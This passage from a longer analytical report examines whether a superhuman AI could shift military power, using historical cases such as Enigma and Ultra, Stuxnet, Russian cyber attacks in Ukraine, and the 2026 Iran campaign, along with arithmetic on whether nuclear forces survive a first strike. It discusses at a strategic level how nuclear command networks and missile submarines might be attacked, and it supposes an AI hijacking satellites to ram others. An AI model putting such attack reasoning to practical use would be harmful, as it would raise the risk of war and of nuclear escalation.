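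Russia has fewer satellites to lose, though Bleddyn Bowen of Durham University points out that it would lose useful military and civilian ones. The risk of losing its own satellites deters a country least if it hardly uses space or expects to lose them anyway. North Korea, for example, has nuclear weapons, missiles that fly far above low orbit, and almost no satellites. Jamming and dazzling leave no debris, so this risk does little to prevent them.

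### Where AI could help an attacker

AI could help in at least four ways, but the evidence for most of them is thin.

A superhuman AI would probably improve tracking and targeting, because software is good at sorting sensor data and could quickly notice when a satellite changes course. But difficulty finding a satellite seldom stops an attacker, because the orbits of most satellites are already public and amateur astronomers track many secret ones.

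Close manoeuvres need fast decisions far from human controllers, but there is good evidence that ordinary software can handle at least some of them. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft steered itself into an asteroid 160 metres wide at about 6 km a second. An AI might do better than ordinary software against a satellite that dodges, but the attacking spacecraft would still be limited by its fuel.

The idea that an AI could coordinate many attacks at once is more speculative. It might jam one network, dazzle spy satellites as they pass over and break into several control centres in the same hour, then adjust the plan as satellites move. This could defeat a defender who relies on switching from one network to another. There is no public evidence that an AI has run such a campaign, and the attacker would need the jammers and lasers in place first.

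The argument that AI would speed up weapon design is also conjecture. The Washington Times (2026) reports a forecast that China's space weapons of 2040 will use AI, which is little evidence of what AI can do now. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, three for design and seven for building and testing. An AI that finished the design in a day would cut the total to about seven years. It could save more time by making tests unnecessary, but an attacker would take a large risk by relying on a weapon that had never flown.

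An AI might get a physical weapon without building one by hijacking other people's satellites and trying to ram them into others nearby. Hijacking a satellite is difficult, though, and operators would probably see many of the collisions coming.

### Surviving the loss of satellites

Defenders can spread a service over many satellites in different orbits, protect them against radiation and prepare to replace them quickly, as ISS Tracker's *U.S. vulnerable to Russian escalation in space, new report warns* describes. Using many satellites works well against missiles but much less well against a nuclear explosion, which can disable satellites across a range of orbits. Replacements would also have to fly through the radiation belt created by the explosion, so they would need shielding or a different orbit.

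A small satellite can be replaced quickly. In 2023 the US Space Force put a small satellite into orbit 27 hours after giving the order, but the satellite and its rocket had been ready for months. Replacing a large geostationary satellite usually takes years unless the owner has a spare.

Armed forces can also navigate without satellites. Inertial systems measure every turn and acceleration to work out how far a vehicle has moved, and an enemy can't jam them because they receive no signal, but their errors grow with time. A good aircraft system may drift by about two kilometres an hour, which is tolerable for finding an airfield but too much for hitting a building. Some missiles correct the drift by sighting stars or comparing the ground below with a stored map. Ground radio beacons can also help, since their signals are much stronger than GPS signals and harder to jam, but they cover only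 the surrounding region and an enemy can bomb them.

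## What codebreaking and cyber attacks have changed in past conflicts

An attacker who can read an enemy's messages or shut down its networks still has to turn that access into a military result, and past wars are the best evidence of how often this works. The strongest precedent is from the Second World War, when Britain and its allies read much of Germany's most secret radio traffic for nearly four years without Germany finding out.

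### Enigma and the Atlantic convoys

German forces encrypted most of their radio messages with Enigma, a machine that used rotating wheels to replace each letter with another. Operators changed the settings every day, and different services used different keys, with about fifty in use at one point. At Bletchley Park in England, Alan Turing and other mathematicians developed machines called bombes to search for each day's settings. The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

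Britain depended on merchant ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoys. German submarines, or U-boats, waited in long lines across the likely routes. They got their orders by radio, which gave the codebreakers a way to find them:

1. Listening stations wrote down the encrypted messages.
2. Bletchley found the day's settings, often by breakfast for the most important keys, and could then read that day's remaining messages as they arrived.
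3. Translated messages went to the Submarine Tracking Room in London. Its head, Rodger Winn, combined them with other reports to estimate where each U-boat was and where it would go next. He called these estimates "useful fictions", according to HistoryNet.
4. The Admiralty ordered convoys to steer around the U-boats.

Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, says that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941. Bletchley broke the naval key that June, and sinkings averaged 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. He cites a calculation that the decrypts saved about 350 ships. Some of the fall had another cause, because Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean.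 (Ultra had a part in that too, since it was helping the British sink the supply ships of Rommel's army in North Africa.)

### The blackout of 1942

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth wheel. The extra wheel gave the machine 26 times as many starting positions, too many for the existing bombes, and Bletchley could not read the U-boats' messages again until December.

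The blackout is a rough test of how much the decrypts helped. For much of it, the U-boats were hunting off the American coast, where many ships at first sailed alone, so rerouting convoys would have helped less. When the U-boats returned to the North Atlantic in the autumn, losses on the convoy routes rose sharply. In October, British sailors took codebooks from the sinking U-boat U-559. The books let Bletchley read the U-boat messages again, and shipping losses fell until the end of February 1943, even though more U-boats were at sea.

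In March 1943, shipping losses came close to a level that Britain could not have sustained. Bletchley had broken the new key, but there were now too many U-boats for convoys to steer around. The Allies ended the crisis by fighting the U-boats with long-range aircraft that covered the middle of the ocean, escort ships with better radar and direction finders, and small aircraft carriers that hunted near the convoys. Germany withdrew its U-boats from the North Atlantic in May. The Allies used decrypts to find U-boats, including the places where they refuelled, but Hinsley says the offensive would have been impossible without the new ships, aircraft and equipment.

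German codebreakers were reading Allied convoy messages in the same period. *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942* (1943), a list by Bletchley's parent organisation, GCCS, records how long after transmission each message turned up in German hands. One about merchant ships in the North Atlantic took 20 days, and others took between 2 and 12. A convoy moving at 9 knots covers more than 4,000 nautical miles in 20 days, so it would already have reached port. *German code breaking in World War II*, a Fandom wiki article, says that between December 1942 and May 1943 the Germans read 80 percent of the messages they intercepted, but only 10 percent in time to act on them. The exact figures are doubtful, but the delays in the British list also suggest that the Germans read many messages too late to use them.

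The Allies were slow to stop the Germans from reading the cipher. A US Navy history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, dates proof of the compromise to May 1943 and the cipher's replacement to 10 June.

### How much Ultra shortened the war

In a second lecture, also called *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1993) estimated that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. Without it, he argued, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, the U-boats would have delayed the build-up of troops and supplies in Britain, and the Normandy landings would have had to wait until at least 1946. He did not think Ultra decided who won, because the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain together were much stronger than Germany.

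Hinsley's estimate varied. According to the British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, he also said that the war would certainly have lasted another year without the codebreakers, and perhaps two. The larger estimates also have to allow for the atomic bomb, which was ready three months after Germany surrendered. When asked about this at the 1993 lecture, Hinsley said there was a good chance the United States would have dropped it on Germany.

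Other historians think the effect was smaller. The BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* reports that John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, accepts that Bletchley hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as others have claimed. Bell (2001) writes in *Decoding History* that historians often inflated Ultra's importance after it became public in 1974. Clay Blair, who wrote a two-volume history of the U-boat war, went further. According to Enos's summary in *Demolishing U-Boat Myths*, Blair held that the U-boats never came close to cutting Britain's supplies. If so, Ultra cannot have saved Britain from defeat at sea. A reply published by the Naval Submarine League objects that Blair relied too heavily on hindsight.

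Ferris doubts that Britain could have won the 1982 Falklands war without GCHQ, which read Argentine orders within hours. That was a short war between evenly matched forces far from Britain, and good intelligence can decide such a war. In a long war between large economies, even the best codebreaking on record probably had more effect on when the war was won than on who won it.

### Why good intelligence often achieved little

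Hinsley's 1992 lecture includes many cases in which Ultra failed to help. Between them they show what has to go right after someone breaks a cipher:

| What had to happen | A case where it didn't |
|---|---|
| The enemy sent the message by radio | German forces in western Europe used landlines until the end of 1943, so Bletchley had nothing to decrypt |
| Codebreakers read it in time | For the first half of the battle of Gazala in 1942, they read the German army's messages at least a week late |
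| Commanders believed it and used it | The Allies might have avoided the defeat at Arnhem and the surprise in the Ardennes in 1944 if they had considered Ultra more carefully |
| They had forces strong enough to act | Britain knew the German plan for invading Crete in 1941 and still lost the island |

The forces also had to act without revealing the source. Before attacking a supply ship in the Mediterranean, the British arranged for an aircraft or submarine to "discover" it and send a sighting report, which the enemy would intercept. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25. In the Atlantic, the British encouraged captured airmen to talk about a miraculous radar that could find U-boats from hundreds of miles away.

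These precautions only partly worked. The drop in sinkings made the U-boat commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, suspicious. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, German intelligence assured him that Enigma was unbreakable, but he insisted on better security anyway, which led to the fourth wheel. Bletchley's success in 1941 therefore helped cause the blackout of 1942.

### Whether to conceal a capability or reveal it

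Suppose each use of a secret source has a 5 percent chance of revealing it to the enemy. After 14 uses, the enemy is more likely than not to have noticed. A government will therefore want to save the source for important occasions, and an advantage it seldom uses may have little effect on the war.

A secret source is even less useful for putting pressure on a rival in peacetime. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examine military capabilities that work only while they are secret. A state that reveals one may lose it, because the rival can take countermeasures. Concealing it brings no political benefit, because a rival that does not know the real balance of power has no reason to give way. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and doubt that the rival could respond effectively.

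By this reasoning, a state that finds a shortcut against one cipher should keep it secret, since the rival could respond by changing ciphers. But if an AI could break each replacement soon after the rival adopted it, its owner could reveal one break and keep others in reserve. Although the rival could still fall back on couriers and one-time pads, they would slow its forces down, which might give the AI's owner a large advantage.

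### Stuxnet

Cyber attacks can also cause physical damage. The best-documented example is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The centrifuges enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Researchers and journalists generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it.

Natanz kept its control computers off the internet. The attackers infected Iranian companies that worked for the plant, so that staff or contractors would carry the program inside on a laptop or USB stick. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant has reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence also helped. The program looked for the plant's particular arrangement of controllers and did nothing to other equipment. An early version closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges, while the operators' screens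 looped 21 seconds of normal readings. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed.

The attackers used four Windows flaws unknown to Microsoft. They also used valid digital signatures, made with keys stolen from two companies in Taiwan. The security company Symantec estimated that writing the program took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting the intelligence work needed to learn how the plant was set up. The New York Times reported that Israel had tested the attack on centrifuges of the same type.

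The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. Nobody outside Iran knows the exact number, because this type of centrifuge often broke down anyway. The Washington Post reported in 2011 that inspectors' cameras had recorded Iran replacing the broken machines within about six months. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from almost nothing to about two years.

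### Ukraine since 2022

Russia had used hacking to cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, for a few hours at most, so many experts expected much worse when it invaded. Besides the attack on Viasat's modems, Russian hackers launched a burst of attacks in the first weeks that erased data on Ukrainian computers. None of these attacks stopped Ukraine's government or army from functioning.

Later attacks had mixed results. In April 2022, defenders stopped an attack on the power grid that Ukrainian officials said would have blacked out two million people. That October, Russian hackers caused a power cut on the same day as a large missile attack. The missiles had much more effect, and President Zelensky said eight days later that Russia had destroyed 30 percent of the country's power stations. In December 2023, hackers who had been inside the phone company Kyivstar's network since at least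 May wiped thousands of its servers and cut off about 24 million customers, some of them for days. Illia Vitiuk, the head of cyber security at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the attack had little effect on the army, which did not depend on civilian networks.

In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman (2022) suggests several reasons for the modest results. Russia had too few hackers to keep up the early pace, its other military institutions were poor at using what the hackers achieved, and Ukraine defended itself well with help from foreign governments and companies. Spying may have been more useful to Russia than destruction, though the public record of it is much thinner. In January 2024, for instance, Ukraine's security service said that Russia had hacked two security cameras in Kyiv and used them to observe air defences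 during a missile attack.

### The 2026 war with Iran

American forces have used cyber attacks more successfully, according to official accounts. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, its Cyber Command helped to stop Iran from firing missiles at the aircraft by exploiting a weak point to disrupt the whole air defence system. Cyber Command also cut off electricity and disabled radars and handheld radios in Caracas in January 2026, while American troops captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Mail.ru's *TR*, a Russian summary of another outlet's report.

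On 2 March 2026, two days into the bombing of Iran, General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers". He said their operations had disrupted communications and sensors, leaving Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate, or respond effectively". According to the transcript, Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), more than 100 aircraft also took off in the first wave, and American forces struck over 1,000 targets in 24 hours. With so many strikes under way, it is impossible to tell from the transcript how much the cyber attacks contributed.

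Caine also said that American and allied defences had already intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles, and that attack drones remained a persistent threat. Iran could evidently still respond, though perhaps less effectively than with working communications. Officials have an interest in making new weapons sound impressive, and they withheld the details others would need to check their claims. ExchangeMonitor's *Hegseth, Caine offer some details, withhold others, on Iran campaign* (2026) notes that Hegseth referred to "classified effects" and that the regional command mentioned "special capabilities" it could not yet disclose.

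Outside evidence is limited. Al Jazeera's *سلاح أمريكا السري الذي عطل دفاعات إيران* (2026) reports that internet traffic in Iran fell to 4 percent of its normal level, but the Iranian government has itself shut down the internet in earlier crises. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* suggests that cyber attacks in Venezuela and Ukraine mattered most at the start of a campaign, when the attacker has more control over conditions and disrupting the enemy's coordination helps most. It was written in the first days of the war, too early to know whether Iran would fit the pattern. Erica Lonergan, a researcher quoted by Mail.ru, warns against assuming that what worked against Iran and Venezuela would work against China.

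### Whether cyber attacks can decide a war

Predictions that cyber attacks will change warfare are more than thirty years old. In *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt argued that an army that knew much more than its enemy could defeat a larger force. In *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake imagined an attack that blacked out American cities, crashed trains and sent satellites out of their orbits within fifteen minutes.

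Nothing like that has happened, but states may be saving their best access for a major war. US officials say that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon has hidden in American infrastructure. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told senators that adversaries want to be able to disrupt military deployments in a crisis, according to Mangalorean's *US cyber, special Operations, central to modern war*. The record so far may therefore understate what cyber attacks could do in a war between great powers.

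Thomas Rid argues in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that an act of war must be violent, force the enemy to do something and have a political purpose. He finds that no cyber attack has met all three conditions, and classes past attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. His argument is partly about definitions, and doesn't settle how much cyber attacks could add to an ordinary war.

*The Myth of Cyberwar* (Gartzke, 2013) argues that damage from cyber attacks is usually temporary, so it matters only if the attacker follows up with soldiers, ships or aircraft while the victim is still disrupted. Cyber attacks therefore mainly help states that are already strong. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion. Stuxnet took the resources of a major power and years of preparation, and its designers limited the damage it did at any one time to avoid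 detection.

Lindsay has also examined what would happen if a quantum computer broke today's public-key encryption. He calls the threat a "self-denying prophecy" because the warnings have led engineers to develop replacements. In *Demystifying the Quantum Threat* (2020) he adds that an intelligence agency able to decrypt messages must still collect the right ones, pick out the few that matter, interpret them and get them to someone who will act on them, while the enemy may be planting false ones. How well an agency does this depends at least as much on its organisation as on its technology.

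### Which of these limits an AI would remove

The sceptics were writing about human hackers and analysts, who are scarce. Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 to about 7,000. Cyber Command ran more than 8,000 missions in 2025, or about 22 a day, and senators worried that its people were overworked. A superhuman AI would change some of the sceptics' arguments much more than others:

| Limit | What it depends on | Would a superhuman AI remove it? |
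|---|---|---|
| Codebreakers and translators work too slowly | Skilled labour | Mostly |
| Analysts can't sort through all the messages | Skilled labour | Mostly, though planted messages might fool it |
| Each attack takes months of expert work | Skilled labour, plus test equipment | Largely for software, less for machinery |
| Victims repair the damage | Labour, spare parts and factories | Partly, by attacking again |
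| A cipher changes once its owner suspects a break | The rival's choices | Partly, by breaking the next one |
| Somebody has to reach an isolated network | Physical access | Hardly |
| Forces have to exploit the advantage | Ships, aircraft and soldiers | No |
| The victim's government has to give in | Politics | No |

AI most weakens Lindsay's point about sorting and interpreting messages. Germany read many convoy messages too late to use them, and an AI could have decrypted, translated and summarised them within seconds. AI also weakens his point about replacements, because it might break a cipher without years of warning.

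Gartzke's argument that damage is temporary depends partly on how much labour repeated attacks take. Russia's cyber attacks in Ukraine slowed after the early part of the war, but an AI that kept finding new flaws might disrupt a network again each time its owner restored it. Since defenders can use AI too, a lasting outage would probably require the attacker to have clearly better AI. Even then, the attacker would need forces ready to take advantage of the outage. In the spring of 1943, the Allies could read the U-boats' messages but still needed more aircraft and escorts to defeat the U-boats.

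An AI could have written Stuxnet much faster than its programmers did, but the attackers would still have needed someone to carry the worm into the plant and probably real centrifuges to test it on.

Better hacking would also do little to determine what the victim's government decides. The war with Iran was still going on two months after the bombing began. *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the two sides had reached only a preliminary deal by mid-June, and that American officials expected Iranian hacking to continue despite it. Ukraine has lost far more electricity to missiles than to hacking, and it has kept fighting.

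## Whether blinding and eavesdropping could undo nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed country can threaten to destroy an attacker's cities even after losing much of its electricity and communications. To dictate terms on anything its rival considered vital, the attacker would need to be very confident that it could destroy the rival's nuclear weapons or prevent their launch.

### What a disarming attack has to achieve

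A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describes three ways to take that ability away. An attacker can destroy the weapons, cut them off from the leaders who would order their use, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

Destroying them would be difficult because nuclear powers protect their weapons in several ways:

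- Submarines can stay under water for months. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.
- Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles. Russia and China can move theirs between hiding places such as tunnels.
- Silos are easy to find, but thick concrete protects them. Leaders who get a warning can also launch the missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive.
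- Bombers are vulnerable on the ground, but crews on alert can take off within minutes.

The attacker has to hit all of these at nearly the same time, because the first explosions would alert whatever was left. Disabling the other side's warning satellites would help against silos and bombers, which depend on a warning, but much less against a submarine at sea, which can survive without one.

### Ten submarines and a shared flaw

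Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives. Sam Winter-Levy, who gave the interview with Lalwani, says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

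Better sensors reduce this risk, but they have to be extremely good. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine, at least one survives about 10 percent of the time. To cut the risk to 1 percent, the attacker needs a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. Mobile launchers make the attack even harder. If the country also has 100 of them and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, it will destroy them all only 37 percent of the time.

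Now suppose that all ten submarines have the same flaw in the equipment that receives their orders. An attack on that flaw has a 95 percent chance of working, and if it works, none of the ten can fire. On average the country still loses the use of 9.5 submarines, but the chance that at least one can retaliate falls from 40 percent to 5 percent.

Even an unreliable exploit can help an attacker more than a large improvement in sensors. If the attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it destroys all ten about 11 percent of the time. Adding an exploit that disables the whole fleet half the time raises this to 55 percent. To reach 55 percent with better sensors alone, the attacker would have to raise its chance against each submarine from 80 to 94 percent.

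Breaking a code could also undermine nuclear deterrence if it revealed where every missile submarine was, as decrypted Enigma messages often did for U-boats. But missile submarines rarely transmit, and their captains can get their patrol areas on paper before they sail. Countries also reduce the danger by having several kinds of weapon with separate communications.

### How an order to retaliate gets through

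In the United States, an order to retaliate would involve roughly these steps:

1. Infrared satellites detect the enemy's launches, and ground radars confirm them some minutes later.
2. Officers brief the president, who reads a code from a card as proof of identity.
3. A command centre sends a short coded order over several channels at once.
4. Crews compare the codes in the order with codes they keep in a safe. At least two people have to agree that the order is genuine.

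Satellites and encryption help with most of this, but there are fallbacks:

| Task | What satellites and encryption do | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an attack | Infrared satellites see the launches | Ground radars; sensors that detect nuclear explosions |
| Let leaders confer | Satellites carry encrypted calls | Landlines; deep bunkers; command aircraft |
| Send the order | Communications satellites reach forces around the world | Low-frequency radio from the ground or from aircraft |
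| Prove it is genuine | Secret codes authenticate it | Sealed codes that the crews already hold |
| Retaliate if the leaders are dead | Little | Authority delegated in advance; sealed letters; Russia's Perimeter system |

Very-low-frequency radio waves travel thousands of kilometres and penetrate some way into seawater, so a submarine can receive them without surfacing. The transmitters on land are huge and easy to bomb, but aircraft can send the same signals through trailing wires several kilometres long. These links are slow, but at 50 bits a second and five bits a character, a 150-character order would take only 15 seconds to send.

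An order this short is also easy to protect without public-key encryption, because staff can deliver symmetric keys or even one-time pads before a patrol. Codebreaking would be more useful against routine messages, such as reports on which weapons are ready.

Hacking is a more plausible threat. An intruder might hide a real attack from the warning system, fake one or delay the launch order. The American system has had serious weaknesses. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) quotes a 1979 military study that called its warning and communications "fragile", and a 2015 audit that still found gaps. The system has also produced false alarms. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers display a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. They could check a faked attack the same way, but if the satellites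 were disabled, they would have only the radars.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. He suggests that an attack might delay retaliation, giving the attacker more time to find submarines and launchers. The Munk School's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War* quotes Jon Lindsay as saying that the difficulty of getting remote access to these networks and secretly controlling them "cannot be overstated". The attacker also can't safely test its software on the real network, because the victim might notice the test and mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

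Cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation and which the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for the same situation. According to the Modern War Institute, this partly automated system passes launch authority to lower levels if a nuclear strike disables the leaders' communications, and Russia has reportedly kept it. Attacking Moscow's communications as part of a nuclear strike could therefore trigger the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

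### Whether the weapons can still hide

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making nuclear weapons harder to protect. More accurate missiles threaten silos, and better sensors threaten weapons that depend on hiding.

Small gains in accuracy make a warhead much more likely to destroy a missile silo. Suppose a warhead must land within 200 metres of a silo to destroy it, and half of an attacker's warheads do. If the attacker halves its typical miss, each warhead's chance of destroying the silo rises from 50 to about 94 percent, because doubling the accuracy multiplies the exponent by four and so cuts the chance of failure from 1/2 to (1/2)^4. With two warheads per silo, the chance rises from 75 percent to more than 99 percent, ignoring duds. An attacker doesn't need AI to make this improvement, and the victim can still launch its missiles before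 the warheads arrive.

Mobile launchers are a better example of what AI could add. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that can drive at 50 km/h, analysts need 30 minutes to find it in the image, and the attacker's missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 50 km of where it was photographed. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 km, covering that circle would take about 280 warheads. An AI that found the launcher instantly would cut the distance to 25 km and the number of warheads to about 70. It could cut the number further by predicting which roads the launcher would use, but it would not shorten the missile's 30-minute flight.

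The launcher's owner can respond cheaply. If the launcher drove 40 percent faster, the attacker would need about twice as many warheads. Lalwani also mentions covering roads with netting and building decoys. An AI could help design the decoys. The Modern War Institute suggests that an AI could also insert fake images into a satellite's feed or run underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine.

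Analysts disagree more about submarines. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, warns that AI could create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. In theory, an AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar that human analysts would miss. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, says that a state might be less confident that it could retaliate if a rival could reliably find its submarines. Winter-Levy replies that the sensors would have to cover tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, including waters where the other side could sabotage them. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

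The Cold War gives some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, it could not count on destroying all of them at once. The Soviet Union later built quieter submarines, and many historians think information from the spy John Walker helped persuade it to do so.

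Countermeasures work only if a state has time to introduce them. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that very fast progress could leave a rival vulnerable for a time. A state that covered the sea floor with sensors would alert its rival, but it could secretly use AI to analyse intelligence it had already collected. Some measures that protect weapons, such as decoys and irregular movements, don't depend on knowing what the attacker has invented, so a cautious state can introduce them early.

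### How sure an attacker has to be

The two sides also disagree about how reliable an attack has to be before a government would try it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, think a government would need to be nearly certain of success, and they doubt that any government could be. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this, trust that none of the targets were decoys, and then fire hundreds of nuclear weapons in an attack that nobody could rehearse.

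Others think a partly successful attack could be worthwhile. The United States has long planned for "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible if a nuclear war seems unavoidable. Supporters of this approach argue that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If an attack destroyed 95 percent of 300 warheads, 15 would remain, and missile defences might stop some of those. In peacetime, almost no political gain would justify such a catastrophic risk, but a leader who believed that the enemy was about to launch all 300 might accept it.

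How much certainty matters therefore depends heavily on the situation. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal strongly deters attack, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. This view is persuasive when applied to a calm government deciding whether to start a war, but less so when applied to a frightened one that thinks a nuclear war has already begun.

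Arsenal size also matters. An attacker probably could not destroy every weapon of a country with many submarines at sea and hundreds of missiles on land unless one failure affected nearly all of them at once. A small arsenal with few hiding places and poor communications is much more vulnerable. A superhuman AI is therefore more likely to give the United States a credible disarming strike against North Korea than against Russia, though some of the capabilities needed for such a strike don't require AI.

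### Canopy Wing

Late in the Cold War, East German intelligence obtained classified American documents about a secret programme called Canopy Wing, allegedly from a source in NATO. As Gartzke and Lindsay recount, the documents described ways to stop the Soviet Union from responding to an attack:

- jamming its communications immediately before the attack
- destroying command centres, including hardened bunkers, with precise weapons
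- short-circuiting communications and weapons systems with microscopic carbon fibres
- using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

These details come from the East German side and are still sketchy, but Gartzke and Lindsay find them consistent with other American programmes of the period for attacking Soviet nuclear forces.

They think the plan would have made sense only alongside a strike on Soviet nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders would eventually have restored their communications, and they would have expected a nuclear attack in the meantime. Their repairs would also have made much of the American intelligence on the old network useless, so the United States could have used the plan only once.

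Computers that imitate a commander's voice are now common, but they would not fool a crew that acted only on orders confirmed by codes in its own safe. Canopy Wing also shows that the intended victim may learn of such a secret plan. The Soviet bloc could look for the weaknesses the documents described, while the United States might have kept believing that the plan would work.

The Soviet leadership already feared an attack of this kind. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes Project RYaN, in which the KGB and East German intelligence searched from 1981 to 1989 for signs of a surprise "decapitation" strike, such as lights left on late in government buildings. A state that expects to lose its communications at the start of a war has a strong reason to look for early warnings, but it may mistake harmless activity for a sign of attack.

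### When only one side knows about the break-in

Governments can reveal a good deal about their nuclear weapons without making them less dangerous, as the Soviet Union did when it paraded missiles through Moscow during the Cold War. They have to keep their hacking abilities secret, because the victim can repair a flaw once it knows about it. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that combining nuclear weapons with secret hacking could cause a war that neither side would have chosen with full information.

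Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are in a dispute over an island. A has secretly broken into B's launch network and believes it can prevent B from retaliating, so it sees no reason to back down. B believes its weapons work, so it doesn't back down either. A could end the crisis by proving that it controls the network, but B would then lock it out. Each side keeps escalating because it expects the other to back down.

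Gartzke and Lindsay work out what might happen in a crisis, depending on whether there has been a break-in and what the target knows:

| | No break-in | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| **Target detects nothing** | Deterrence works normally | War is more likely, because the two sides have different beliefs about who would win |
| **Target detects a break-in but can't fix it** | It is a false alarm, and the rival can bluff | The attacker may briefly be able to force concessions, or the target may fire while it still can |
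| **Target detects a break-in and fixes it** | Mistrust grows over something that never happened | The balance is restored, but mistrust grows |

They expect the danger to be greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is more likely to break in, and the weak one is less likely to notice. They also describe the overall risk as very small, because nuclear crises are rare.

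A superhuman AI hacker would make successful break-ins more likely, even against states with good defences. It might also let its owner reveal one flaw to prove it could break in, while keeping others in reserve. The other side might then compromise, but it might instead use its weapons for fear of losing them.

An experiment suggests that overconfidence in one's own cyberattacks may be a greater danger than fear of the enemy's. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes a wargame in which 580 players managed a crisis between nuclear powers. Players who worried that their own command systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Players who had a way to hack the enemy's command system tended to trust the hack too much and attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Players in a game risk nothing, so real leaders might be more cautious.

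Some players who feared hacking delegated launch authority in advance or automated part of the process. Real governments may do the same. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have warned that fear of AI attacks could lead states to remove steps from their launch procedures, according to Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). In 2022 North Korea said it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such measures make a disarming attack harder, but they increase the chance that an error or a false alarm starts a war.

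### Satellites that serve both kinds of war

An attack on satellites could lead to nuclear war even if the attacker intended to fight only a conventional one. The American satellites that warn of a nuclear attack can also detect conventional missiles and alert defences against them. Some communications satellites carry both ordinary military messages and nuclear orders.

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, examines what happens when someone attacks such dual-use systems. Suppose China is losing conventional missiles to American defences in a war over Taiwan and disables the satellites that help those defences. Washington loses part of its warning of a nuclear attack and has to guess why. Acton identifies three ways in which this could lead to nuclear use:

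- The victim may fear for its own weapons and use them first.
- It may misread the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".
- It may worry that it will soon lose the systems it needs to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and act while it still has them. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window".

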